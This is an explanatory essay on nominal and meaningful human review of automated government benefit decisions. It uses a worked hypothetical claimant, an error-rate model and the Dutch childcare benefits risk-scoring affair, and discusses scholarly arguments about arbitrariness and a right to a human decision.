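# Nominal human review of automated government decisions

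## What is human review of an automated government decision?

In human review of an automated government decision, an official examines a result that a computer system has produced about one person. The result may be a refusal of housing benefit, a demand for repayment, or a flag that sends a file to fraud investigators. The official may review it before it takes effect or only after the person complains. Many governments respond to concerns about such systems by saying that an official makes the final decision. How well this answers the concerns depends on what the official can find out about the result and do about it.

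### The decision and the duties that come with it

An administrative decision is a decision by a public authority that fixes one person's rights, benefits, debts or duties. Canada's federal government uses a slightly wider definition. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for federal departments, the term covers any decision under official powers that "affects legal rights, privileges or interests". The examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include permits, benefits, entry to the country and the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct. An investigation can do considerable harm to a person even though it doesn't settle what they are entitled to.

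The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law, lists the usual duties of an authority making a decision. The authority must have a legal power to decide and use it for the purpose for which it was granted. A mayor who refuses a bar licence to protect a bar the mayor owns breaks this rule, even if the refusal could be defended on other grounds. The authority must also weigh every relevant fact and ignore irrelevant ones, hear the person before deciding, give reasons, and leave a way to challenge the outcome. National laws differ a lot in detail, but della Cananea and Parona (2024), in *Administrative Procedure Acts in Europe*, found that the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons seem to apply in all of them.

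The reasons given for a decision must let the parties learn why the authority decided as it did and let a court check the decision, according to *Reasoned decision*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's highest administrative courts. A decision that gives only "not eligible" as its reason meets neither requirement.

Some decisions also involve discretion, meaning the law lets the authority choose among several lawful outcomes. For example, an authority has plenty of discretion under a rule that pays people in "exceptional hardship", but none if the rule pays everyone with an income below a set figure. The Council of Europe advises against fully automating decisions that leave plenty of discretion.

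### Formulas, learned models and degrees of automation

Many of the systems that produce these results are fixed formulas. People write the rules in advance, and the computer applies them in the same way to every file. Others are learned models, which extract statistical patterns from past cases and use them to score new ones. Ferrari Zumbini explains in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that an official can reason from a formula's rule to its result, but with a learned model often has the result first and must work backwards to find reasons for it.

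Public debate tends to call both rule-based systems and machine learning "AI". Regulators mostly cover both on purpose. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, covers systems with predetermined rules as well as AI, and the Canadian directive covers everything from simple rules to neural networks. But the Canadian guide leaves out programs that only automate a calculation or apply clear criteria from legislation. Those programs can still produce wrong results, for example when the arithmetic is correct but the income figure entered is wrong.

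A decision is fully automated if a system makes it alone, and partly automated if the system supplies a score, a summary or a recommendation and an official decides. When a person must act before an automated result takes effect, the arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares such a person to a gate, because nothing happens without them, and contrasts them with a switch, a person who may step in while the process runs on if they do nothing. If a refusal letter waits in a queue until an official approves it, the official is a gate. If it goes out at midnight unless the official stops it, the official is a switch. In either role, the official may or may not think about the case before clicking.

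### One claim, from the form to the appeal

Take an invented claimant, Maria Lind, who cleans offices. In March she loses the second of her two jobs and her monthly pay falls from €1,900 to €1,200. She claims housing benefit. The rules in her country pay €400 a month, minus half of any income above €1,000. For a monthly income *Y* of at least €1,000, the benefit is

*B* = max(0, 400 − 0.5 × (*Y* − 1,000)).

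On her present pay she should receive €300.

Before Lind opens the form, officials and contractors have already shaped her result by choosing which register the system reads incomes from and how suspicious a claim must look to be flagged. Ferrari Zumbini counts this as the first of three kinds of human supervision. The second takes place while the system runs, and the third after it has produced its output. The people at this first stage can change the outcome of thousands of claims, but they cannot see Lind's.

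She enters €1,200 and attaches her dismissal letter. At this point only she can act on the claim, and she can see the form's fields but doesn't know what the system will compare them with. The system's design determines whether a claimant can correct a mistake. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses a hypothetical drawn from Dutch experience, in which a restaurant owner applies online for a pandemic bonus. The last page tells her that she does not qualify but gives no reason. The platform lets her neither correct the application nor send another, so nobody will ever know whether a clerical mistake cost her the money. Under the Council of Europe's principles, an authority should not reject someone automatically even for using the wrong form, and its officials should help.

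Next the system fetches Lind's income from the tax register, which does not yet reflect her dismissal and still lists €1,900. The formula gives 400 − 450, which is negative, so her benefit is zero. A second program, a model trained on past fraud investigations, compares her declared income with the registered one and gives her claim a risk score of 78 out of 100. No person takes part in these steps. If the system keeps a log, someone may be able to reconstruct them later, and Ferrari Zumbini compares such logs to the minutes of an ordinary proceeding.

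Any score above 70 flags the file and sends it to a caseworker, a front-line official who deals with individual claimants. Whether the caseworker can catch a mistake depends largely on what the screen shows. If it shows "€0", a red mark and the words "income discrepancy", the caseworker has a suspicion but no way to test it. If it shows both income figures with their dates, next to the dismissal letter, the caseworker can spot the mistake in about a minute and confirm it by phoning Lind.

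At sign-off, the caseworker can approve the refusal or override it, replacing the system's result with a different one. Approval takes one click, but an override in this office requires a written justification and a supervisor's consent. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) presents a very similar scenario for Avola, a real tool that supports benefit caseworkers. The public register of algorithms describes Avola as decision support and gives caseworkers the final say. But if a check against government records fails because the records are out of date, and the caseworker does not notice, the citizen loses a benefit they are entitled to. The study attributes the caseworker's mistake to an office culture that treats legal automation as objective and error-free, which seems a fairer explanation than carelessness.

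Lind's letter reads, "Your income exceeds the limit," but omits the €1,900 figure behind the decision. If the letter had included that figure and its date, she could have cleared the matter up herself. The Council of Europe asks for reasons that explain the logic of the decision in the specific case, and considers a general account of how the algorithm works insufficient.

She can still appeal, though her rent will fall due in the meantime. The first step is usually an internal review, in which another official of the same authority reconsiders the decision. She may then reach a tribunal with the power of merits review, which means it reconsiders the whole decision, including the facts, and can substitute its own. A court with narrower powers may consider only whether the authority acted lawfully, and send the case back if it did not. At each stage she can submit the dismissal letter again,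 and the reviewer can look beyond the system's output to the evidence, provided that the authority kept it.

### What the caseworker needs and what the claimant needs

An automated decision is explainable if someone can state which facts and rules produced the result in that particular case. The caseworker needs this explanation before signing, in enough detail to check it, for example that the €1,900 figure comes from the tax register as of December. Lind needs an explanation afterwards, in plain language, so that she knows what to dispute. The same explanation may not serve both of them. A table of the risk model's statistical weights might help a trained reviewer but would be useless to Lind.

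Reversibility is the possibility of cancelling a decision and undoing its effects. The caseworker needs a working override and the ability to stop anything the result has already set off, such as a fraud inquiry. Lind needs more than this, because a new decision in June can restore her benefit from March but can't get back a flat she lost in May.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making sorts systems into four levels of impact, from effects that are brief and reversible to effects that are irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two upper ones. These levels come from the text before June 2025, when the government amended the directive to strengthen transparency, testing and senior accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The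 grading is sensible, but it means that the government relies most on human review where a missed error is hardest to repair.

Recourse is a usable way for the affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected. A right of appeal does little for someone who cannot find out why they were refused, or who will be homeless before the hearing. Caseworkers also need a way to report faults to whoever maintains the system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* lists failure to request a change among the ways a system gets worse over time. Without such a request, Lind's caseworker could correct her claim and then see the next one refused because of the same outdated register.

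### Secret systems and complex systems

A caseworker may be unable to explain a result because the system's rules are kept secret, or because the rules are open to inspection but too complex to follow.

Lind's benefit formula fits on one line, but if the authority hides it from its own staff, or hides which register supplies the income, the caseworker is no more able to check the result than if a neural network had produced it. Secrecy can also keep experts from reviewing a system. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements, and that the regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

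Courts can remedy secrecy by ordering disclosure. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of Bosco, a program that checks eligibility for a social subsidy. Ferrari Zumbini reports that French administrative courts do not accept trade secrets as a ground for withholding information when an algorithm affects individual rights.

A complex system can remain hard to understand even after it is disclosed. Ferrari Zumbini warns that full disclosure may overwhelm the reader with technical material that nobody can decipher. The largest language models have billions of parameters, and the EDPS notes that even experts struggle to interpret them. Software can produce approximate explanations of such models after the fact, but many scholars would rather keep the models out of high-stakes decisions and use decision trees or written rules,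 which a reviewer can follow step by step. Written rules can also become complex once they have enough exceptions. An authority's system can be both secret and complex.

### Nominal and meaningful review

Review is nominal when a person formally approves a result but lacks the information, power or time to change it for good reason. It is meaningful when the reviewer can understand the result, weigh other facts and change the outcome. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it.

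The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). In Lind's case, the software must let the caseworker change the result, and the screen must show the facts needed to judge it. The caseworker must also be free to use the override without fear of a reprimand, and must want to get the claim right. A target for closed files can undermine that motivation. A reviewer may meet all four conditions and still defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence that should prompt doubt. The decision is then in practice automated, and some writers call the arrangement "quasi-automation".

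Reviewers may lack time simply because their office is short of staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment on why people feel a loss of control, asked respondents to imagine a welfare office where a human supervisor must approve every decision. After staff cuts, the remaining officers can't keep up and approve most results without real review. Real disputes over the Dutch childcare benefits system, the profiling of job seekers in Poland and Australia's Robodebt scheme have raised the same questions about information, power and time.

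A high approval rate does not by itself prove that review is nominal. If a system is right in 98 of 100 cases, a careful reviewer approves those 98 and an inattentive one approves all 100, so their decisions differ only in the two cases the system got wrong.

### Why governments want a person at the end

The most concrete reason for involving a human is to comply with the law. Ferrari Zumbini's comparison of national laws shows that Germany allows full automation only where the law leaves no room for discretion or assessment. Austria's general procedure law requires an authorised person to approve and sign written decisions. A signature satisfies this rule even if the signatory understood nothing, and Ferrari Zumbini calls it "merely formal". A 2025 Italian statute limits AI to a supporting role and makes the individual decision-maker solely responsible.

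Another motive for human review is accountability, since a machine cannot be held accountable for a mistake. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the authority can be responsible without a human reviewer. The Council of Europe holds the authority fully responsible for its decisions even when a system delivers them, and Spanish law attributes fully automated acts to the authority even though no official is involved. Lind's wrongful refusal would be the authority's error with or without a caseworker's name on it, though the name would give people someone to ask or blame.

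Human review may also affect public trust, since people may accept a refusal more readily if they believe somebody looked at their case. The EDPS sees a danger in this belief, because officials and the public may assume that a reviewer will catch the system's errors, and the authority may then test the system less thoroughly. The Trump administration cut back stages of human oversight in US federal agencies, citing efficiency. Still, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green describes human oversight as a centrepiece of efforts to regulate such systems worldwide, and objects that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption about what overseers can do.

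## Why is a sign-off arbitrary if the reviewer cannot explain, change or reverse the result?

An official act can be arbitrary in at least three senses. It may lack reasons. It may not depend on the facts of the case, so that nothing the person showed could have changed it. Or nobody may be answerable for it, because no one has both the duty to account for it and the power to correct it.

These faults can occur separately. If Maria Lind's caseworker refused her housing benefit on a coin toss, there would be no reason for the refusal. If the office refused every claim filed on a Friday, it would be applying a rule evenly, but her pay could not affect the outcome. If no official, tribunal or court can reopen a refusal, the office is accountable to nobody for it, even if it gave careful reasons.

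*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that a consistent decision can still be arbitrary. In their example, a coach always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The choice is arbitrary because the colour does nothing to help the team win. The chapter also points out that software can make it hard to say who is responsible for a decision, since no one seems to have made it.

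The argument against a powerless sign-off has four steps:

1. A public authority owes a person a decision that has reasons, responds to the facts and has someone to answer for it.
2. An automated result may fall short in any of these respects, which is why the authority adds an official.
3. The official can make up the shortfall only by explaining the result, changing it or reversing its effects.
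4. If the official can do none of these, the decision has the same faults after the signature as before it.

A refusal signed by a powerless official can still be correct, but the signature is no evidence that it is. Lind's caseworker would have signed a result of €300 just as readily as one of €0. In *What's in the Box?*, a legal study of the duty to explain administrative decisions, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that the mere existence of human intervention does not satisfy that duty.

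### Taking away one power at a time

Suppose the caseworker can change the refusal of Lind's claim, or reverse it later, but cannot explain it because the screen shows only "€0" and a red mark. The caseworker then has no reason to approve the refusal or to override it. Being able to change or reverse refusals doesn't help, because the caseworker cannot tell which ones are wrong.

A reviewer can sometimes do without an explanation of the system's result. If the benefit rules are public and Lind's payslip is on file, the caseworker can calculate the €300 without knowing how the system arrived at zero. The reviewer only needs some way to reach a reasoned answer, and an explanation is usually the quickest because it shows where to look. For the fraud score of 78, it may be the only way, since there is no rule the caseworker could apply by hand.

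A caseworker may instead be able to explain the result but not change it. The caseworker knows that the tax register is out of date, but the software accepts only "approve", or the supervisor turns down every override. The refusal is unresponsive to the facts, even though Lind's evidence has reached someone who understands it. The explanation may help Lind on appeal if the caseworker passes it on, but it cannot change the decision the caseworker is signing. A power to reverse the result is a partial substitute for the power to change it, provided the caseworker can reverse it before Lind loses the flat.

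A caseworker who can explain and change the result beforehand, but cannot reverse it afterwards, is in a better position than either of these, and the review can do real good. But reviewers miss things, and evidence arrives late. If the tax office corrects its register in April and nobody can act on the correction, the refusal stands, answerable to nobody, even though every official who looks at it agrees that it is wrong.

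Someone other than the caseworker can hold the power to reverse the decision. A tribunal with merits review would be enough, provided Lind can reach it in time. Irreversible effects do not by themselves make a decision arbitrary. A council that hears the owner and then demolishes a dangerous building may have excellent reasons, but it cannot undo a mistake, so the check beforehand has to be good.

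Even when the caseworker has none of these powers, their signature can affect who is blamed. Green argues that human oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto lower-level staff. In Lind's office, the letter includes the caseworker's name but not the names of the people who chose the outdated register.

### What a reviewer does to the error rate

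Many governments hope that a person and a machine together will decide better than either would alone. Solove and Matsumi (2024) call a version of this hope the "Better Together Argument". They distinguish it from the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should make decisions because people make them so badly. They doubt both arguments for decisions about people. An office can partly calculate whether adding a reviewer reduces its errors.

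Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a claimant qualifies. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of wrong results that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right results that the reviewer overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong result makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. The error rate after review is therefore the wrong results the reviewer missed plus the right results the reviewer spoiled:

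*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review the error rate is *e*. Review lowers it only if *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

More than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be correct. If the office handles 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, 500 results are wrong and 9,500 are right, so *d*/*f* must exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19.

| Reviewer | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors left |
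|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Overrides 4% at random | 20 | 380 | 860 |
| *d* = 60%, *f* = 5% | 300 | 475 | 675 |
| *d* = 40%, *f* = 1% | 200 | 95 | 395 |

The reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes also makes 5% of the correct results wrong. There are so many correct results that the office would be better off with no review. The reviewer who catches only 40% of the mistakes does better because they leave correct results alone.

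The required ratio also rises as the system improves. It must exceed 4 at an error rate of 20%, and 99 at an error rate of 1%. A reviewer who was useful when the system made many errors may therefore do harm once engineers have fixed most of its faults.

For a caseworker who cannot change results, *d* and *f* are both zero, so all 500 errors remain. A caseworker who can override results but has no information overrides right and wrong ones at the same rate. If that rate is *r*, the error rate becomes *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*). When the system is right more than half the time, this grows with *r*, so the error rate is lowest if the caseworker never overrides.

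So approving everything is a sensible response for an uninformed reviewer. Automation bias may also encourage approval, but an unbiased official would approve everything too. A manager who mistook the high approval rate for laziness and set a quota of overrides would get results like those in the second row of the table. The remedy is better information, reliable enough to change the reviewer's decision. If the red "income discrepancy" mark appeared on 60% of wrong results and 10% of right ones, it would appear on 300 wrong results and 950 right ones, so a marked result would have a 24% chance of being wrong. A caseworker who could only approve or override would still do better to approve it.

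But 24% is ample reason to make a phone call, and the model leaves out what the reviewer could learn from one. It treats *d* and *f* as fixed, when in practice they depend on what the reviewer can find out. Some of that information cannot be entered in the software. Barocas and colleagues describe an automated assessment of whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver, which included a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. A reviewer who had met that person could override the result with almost no risk of being wrong.

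The model also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that the 10,000 results are all refusals, and that wrongly refusing someone like Lind does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying someone else. Review then reduces the total harm if the ratio *d*/*f* exceeds only 1.9. If a wrongful refusal is twenty times as bad, even random overrides reduce the harm, though the sensible response would then be for the authority to stop refusing people based on this system's results.

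Finally, the formula assumes that each case has a right answer. This is reasonable for an income limit but much less so for a rule about "exceptional hardship". Careful officials may disagree about who meets such a rule, and nobody can state the system's error rate without first deciding whose judgment is right.

### Does a formula treat like cases alike?

One reply to the argument is that a formula already protects people from arbitrary treatment because it always gives the same result for the same inputs, which no team of officials can promise. On this view, each override makes the office less predictable. The reply has some merit. Green describes a dilemma for front-line officials, who must treat everyone equally by following rules and also respond to each person's circumstances. He sees no objectively correct balance between the two.

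Still, two people with the same inputs may not be in the same situation. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, an article on the ethics of arbitrary algorithms, Creel and Hellman (2022) follow the legal scholar Peter Westen in pointing out that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. Housing benefit in Lind's country depends on current income. Another cleaner who earns €1,200 and has an up-to-date tax record gets €300, while Lind gets nothing. The formula has treated Lind like someone who really earns €1,900, even though her situation is like the other cleaner's. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach similarly hold that predictive systems operating against a background of structural injustice, left to themselves, have too crude a model of which cases are relevantly similar.

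In Lind's case, a better register would solve the problem as well as a better reviewer would. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, gives a reason for human judgment that would hold even with better data. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. This seems right for "exceptional hardship", where the relevant circumstances may be ones that nobody thought to list. The argument is weaker for Lind's benefit formula, because the law leaves nothing to judge once the income figure is correct.

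Binns also acknowledges that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and that uneven use of human judgment can create inequities. If one caseworker reads dismissal letters and another doesn't, two claimants in the same position will get different results. This is a real drawback of meaningful review, and nominal review avoids it only because the official contributes no judgment.

### Human officials are opaque too

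In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Huq argues that other people's minds are as opaque as machine-learning tools. People often cannot say how they reached a conclusion, and may not be candid when they can. Engineers can keep tamper-evident records, test how small changes to the inputs alter the result, or choose a model that is easy to interpret. Huq finds no stable difference in transparency between human and machine decisions.

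The argument holds even if most of this is true. Barocas and colleagues quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that decision systems require reasons precisely because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to error. Nobody expects those reasons to report the official's thoughts accurately. Olsen and colleagues likewise distinguish a causal explanation from a legal one. They discuss a Danish parent who seeks compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the authority refuses, the parent needs to know why the illness does not count as serious under the statute, which they could not learn from the software's mathematics.

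By this standard, Lind's caseworker could explain the refusal by citing the €1,900 and its date, without understanding the code. The argument doesn't depend on machines being especially opaque, because signing the refusal would be just as arbitrary if a human specialist had sent the caseworker only the word "no".

### Is arbitrariness itself the wrong?

Creel and Hellman accept that algorithms can be arbitrary but deny that this in itself wrongs anyone. They consider whether "arbitrary" might mean unpredictable, unconstrained by rules or unreasonable, and choose a version of the last, on which a decision is arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims poorly. A hiring manager who interviews only candidates in purple shoelaces is probably hurting the business, but the rejected candidates have no right that the manager pursue the firm's interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman think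 the moral problem begins when many employers use the same tool, or tools built on the same data, and so shut the same person out of a wide range of opportunities.

Creel and Hellman's main examples are employers and lenders, although they think the argument extends further. They also allow exceptions, including promises and settings such as criminal justice where the stakes create a duty of accuracy. A benefits office looks closer to these exceptions than to a hiring manager. Under the law, someone on Lind's pay receives €300, and she may have signed a lease expecting that amount. Barocas and colleagues add that governments often have a legal duty to act on a rational basis, because they hold a monopoly over certain decisions and a person cannot take the case to a competitor. A rejected job applicant can try another firm, but there is only one housing benefit office, so a single refusal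 shuts Lind out everywhere. This is close to the situation that Creel and Hellman find troubling.

They also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with arbitrariness. Explanations help expose forbidden grounds such as race, show people what they could change, and let them correct false data. In one of their examples, a lender tells Jane Doe that it refused her because of an earlier bankruptcy, and she can reply that she never filed for one. Lind's €1,900 is the same kind of mistake. A defender of the argument could therefore accept most of their analysis and say that the wrong done to Lind is a broken statutory promise, or a false statement that nobody would correct. Either gives her a complaint, whether or not "arbitrary" is the best word for it.

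### Huq's case against the human remedy

Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. He concludes that in most cases people should instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

Huq tests this on an anecdote from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. One conscientious person investigated and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. Huq replies that an error does not by itself establish a wrong, since we accept some mistaken convictions even in criminal trials. He asks instead whether the system as a whole was flawed. He argues that adding a human would probably increase the total number of errors, and that reviewing individual files takes time away from testing the system. He does not object to audits or other system-wide checks.

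The arithmetic supports his view when the system is accurate and the reviewer knows little, but not when the reviewer can look up facts that the system lacked, as the person who helped Taylor did. How many reviewers can do this depends on their offices and software, so no general argument can settle it.

Huq also holds that machine decisions have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the model. That argument holds for the choice of a rule but not for the €1,900, because no designer ever had a reason to believe that Lind was earning that much in March. An audit would have to cover the register as well as the formula to find the problem.

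Elsewhere in the article, Huq nearly concedes the point for one class of decisions. He borrows the philosopher Martin Smith's example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past sees that it is blue, and would have believed otherwise if it had been another colour. Huq has no general objection to using statistical evidence for predictions, but thinks a difficulty can arise when officials use it to establish a past fact and hold someone responsible. A finding of fraud is that kind of decision. A caseworker who signs one because of a score of 78 is relying, like the laptop's owner, on what is usually true. Phoning Lind's former employer would give the caseworker evidence about Lind's own case, as looking at the screen did for the friend.

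The objection to these sign-offs does not depend on a right to a human decision. An authority persuaded by Huq could remove the caseworker from routine claims, test the system and its data in public, and give claimants a quick way to correct mistakes. But it would have no grounds for keeping a caseworker who cannot explain, change or reverse the result, and offering their signature in place of the testing.

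## What did Dutch officials check in the childcare benefits system?

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded tens of thousands of euros back from a single family. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. One part of the affair was a learned model that selected applications for officials to check by hand. These officials had far more power than Maria Lind's caseworker, since they could approve an application, reduce the benefit or stop it, but they had no idea why a file had reached them.

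### How the model picked applications

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income ones. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, paid it in advance and settled the account after the year ended, so an early mistake could grow into a large debt. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. Toeslagen told the investigators that the model was meant to catch mistakes before such debts built up. Officials were also concerned about fraud. Around the time they developed the model, a scandal broke about a gang that had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

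Software calculated a draft award from each parent's entries. Once a month, Toeslagen turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions, nearly always without anyone looking at them. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model first gave each draft a risk score between 0 and 1. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November, gives an average score of 0.05, with over 90% of applications scoring below 0.2.

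The applications with the highest scores went to caseworkers. An employee told the data protection authority that these were the top 100, while Toeslagen said they were, in principle, all those scoring above 0.8 plus the next highest. According to the ministry, the number depended on how many caseworkers were free. Whether a parent's application was checked therefore depended partly on staffing and on other applicants' scores.

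Selection affected new applicants before any caseworker opened their file, because they had to wait for their money, sometimes for several months. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which led parliament to demand details of the model, states that selection immediately suspended a parent's payments. According to the ministry, however, people who already received the benefit kept their old amount, and Toeslagen held back only the increase they had asked for.

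The model also scored claims for rent benefit. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen counted about 26,000 childcare applications that the model had selected. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them.

### What the score was made of

Toeslagen's staff chose several dozen indicators, including income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. They then gave the software thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. The software identified which indicators tended to occur with mistakes and weighted them accordingly. A small personal contribution (the share of the fees that parents pay themselves) was often a strong sign of a mistake.

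The first examples included cases from a forerunner of the authority's fraud register, as the ministry disclosed in a second letter of 8 December, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Later examples included the results of checks that the model itself had triggered, along with some applications that staff had picked at random. The scores therefore depended on how caseworkers judged files. Caseworkers applied the law so strictly that a small unpaid part of the personal contribution could make a whole claim "incorrect". Applications that resembled such a claim then scored higher, whether or not anyone had tried to cheat.

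One indicator was whether a parent was a Dutch citizen. Dutch parents with a second nationality counted as citizens. Not being a citizen raised the score but could not lead to selection by itself. Toeslagen dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the use of Dutch nationality as an indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. Parents without Dutch nationality could still qualify for the benefit. Citizens of other EU countries qualify if they have registered with a Dutch municipality, and people from outside the EU qualify if they have a valid residence permit. Toeslagen could have built an indicator from those conditions, which would have predicted errors better and relied less on nationality.

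In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, officials compared the parents whom the model had selected from 2015 to 2019 with all recipients of childcare benefit:

| | Selected parents | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

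The last row is about the personal number the Dutch government uses for each resident. Toeslagen used the number's age to estimate how long someone had been in the country.

These figures don't show how much citizenship counted on its own. The ministry pointed out that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, and that most selected parents would probably have stayed in the top group if one of their characteristics had been different. That is a weak defence when one of the other characteristics is a citizen number issued two years earlier, which is a rough sign of recent immigration.

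### What the caseworker received

Amnesty International reports that the official who checked a file had no information about why its score was high. In its November letter, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that caseworkers did not know the score either. They had the application, the office's records (which included the parent's nationality) and the legal requirements. The requirements for childcare benefit included rules on the parents' working hours, their personal contribution and whether the childcare provider was on the official register.

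Caseworkers made real decisions about benefits. The model did not propose a refusal for them to sign, and in about a third of cases they left the benefit alone or raised it. When they cut a benefit, they could give a reason, such as an unpaid contribution. But they could not examine the grounds for suspicion. If a parent had scored highly because of her income and citizenship, the caseworker could not reject that as a poor reason and close the file.

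One reason to hide a score is that a caseworker who sees 0.93 may look harder for faults than one who sees 0.3, which is a form of automation bias. But hiding it works only if the file looks like any other, and these files went to a supervision team. The ministry's analysts later traced them through work orders headed "high risk", though it is unclear whether caseworkers saw those words. A caseworker could easily have assumed that something was wrong without knowing what.

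Showing caseworkers the indicators might not have helped much. The software weighed them in combination. For instance, two people registered at an address could be a parent and child or two adults without children, so the software combined the number of people with the number of children living there. The Dutch Ministry of Finance says nobody can work out how much any single indicator added to a score.

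Some inputs would still have given the caseworker something to check, unlike a parent being single, poor or foreign. One was the number of hours a parent would have to work to justify the childcare she had claimed, which the caseworker could have compared with her payslips.

### A search without a suspicion

Lind's caseworker knew that two income figures disagreed, so one phone call could resolve the discrepancy. A Dutch caseworker with no specific discrepancy to check had to decide whether to request a few documents or complete evidence for a longer period.

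The more documents a caseworker requests, the likelier it is that one of them will have something wrong with it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each document independently has a 3% chance of some formal defect. The chance of at least one defect among *n* documents is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This comes to 9% for three documents and 46% for twenty, even though the family is equally honest in both cases.

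So the model wasn't necessarily good at finding bad claims, even though caseworkers cut or stopped 60 to 70% of the benefits. A fair test would compare those results with results from randomly chosen applications that caseworkers had checked just as thoroughly.

Missing paperwork seems to account for many of the stopped benefits. For its 2024 study, Dienst Toeslagen sampled 600 childcare files that the model had selected, including 100 in which caseworkers had stopped the benefit. In 92 of those 100 cases, caseworkers had asked for information in writing, and 88 of the parents sent only part of it or nothing. Caseworkers sent reminders to six of them. The law required caseworkers to send a reminder and let its deadline pass before stopping the money, but in some work processes Toeslagen sent the reminder and stopped the money at the same time. The ministry also admits that Toeslagen sometimes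 lost documents or failed to record them properly, and then wrongly corrected the benefit.

### What parents could find out

According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which information was false, or which evidence was missing, often got no answer. The 2024 study appears to contradict this. In the childcare sample, 441 of the 448 request letters stated clearly what information the parent should send. The agency's own staff judged the letters' clarity, although two outside professors reviewed the study. Amnesty relied partly on a 2017 report by the National Ombudsman about 232 families, who were not a sample of the model's selections.

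Both accounts may well be right. In a letter, the office can list the documents a parent must send without telling her which fact it doubts. If she sends them and still loses the benefit, she needs to know what was wrong with them, and Amnesty's complaint seems to be mostly about that stage. Parents also could not correct mistakes in the data behind their scores, because they could not find out that the model existed. Even a willing caseworker could not have told them what had prompted the check.

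Parents could object to the decision, but few did. Of nearly 93,000 selected applications for the two benefits, about 3,700 led to an objection and 334 to a court appeal. In the childcare sample, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so the others might have won less often. Still, a success rate of about two-thirds casts doubt on the decisions that nobody challenged.

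### Causes outside the model

Much of the damage came from how the office responded when it found a fault. Until October 2019, Toeslagen could treat parents who had not paid their full contribution as having no right to any benefit. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same effect. A parent who had received €12,000 and left €200 of her own contribution unpaid could have to repay the entire €12,000.

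The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this "all or nothing" reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, the independent judges who heard parents' appeals applied the same rule as the caseworkers. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), parliament's first inquiry blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority, and concluded that the law had not required such severity.

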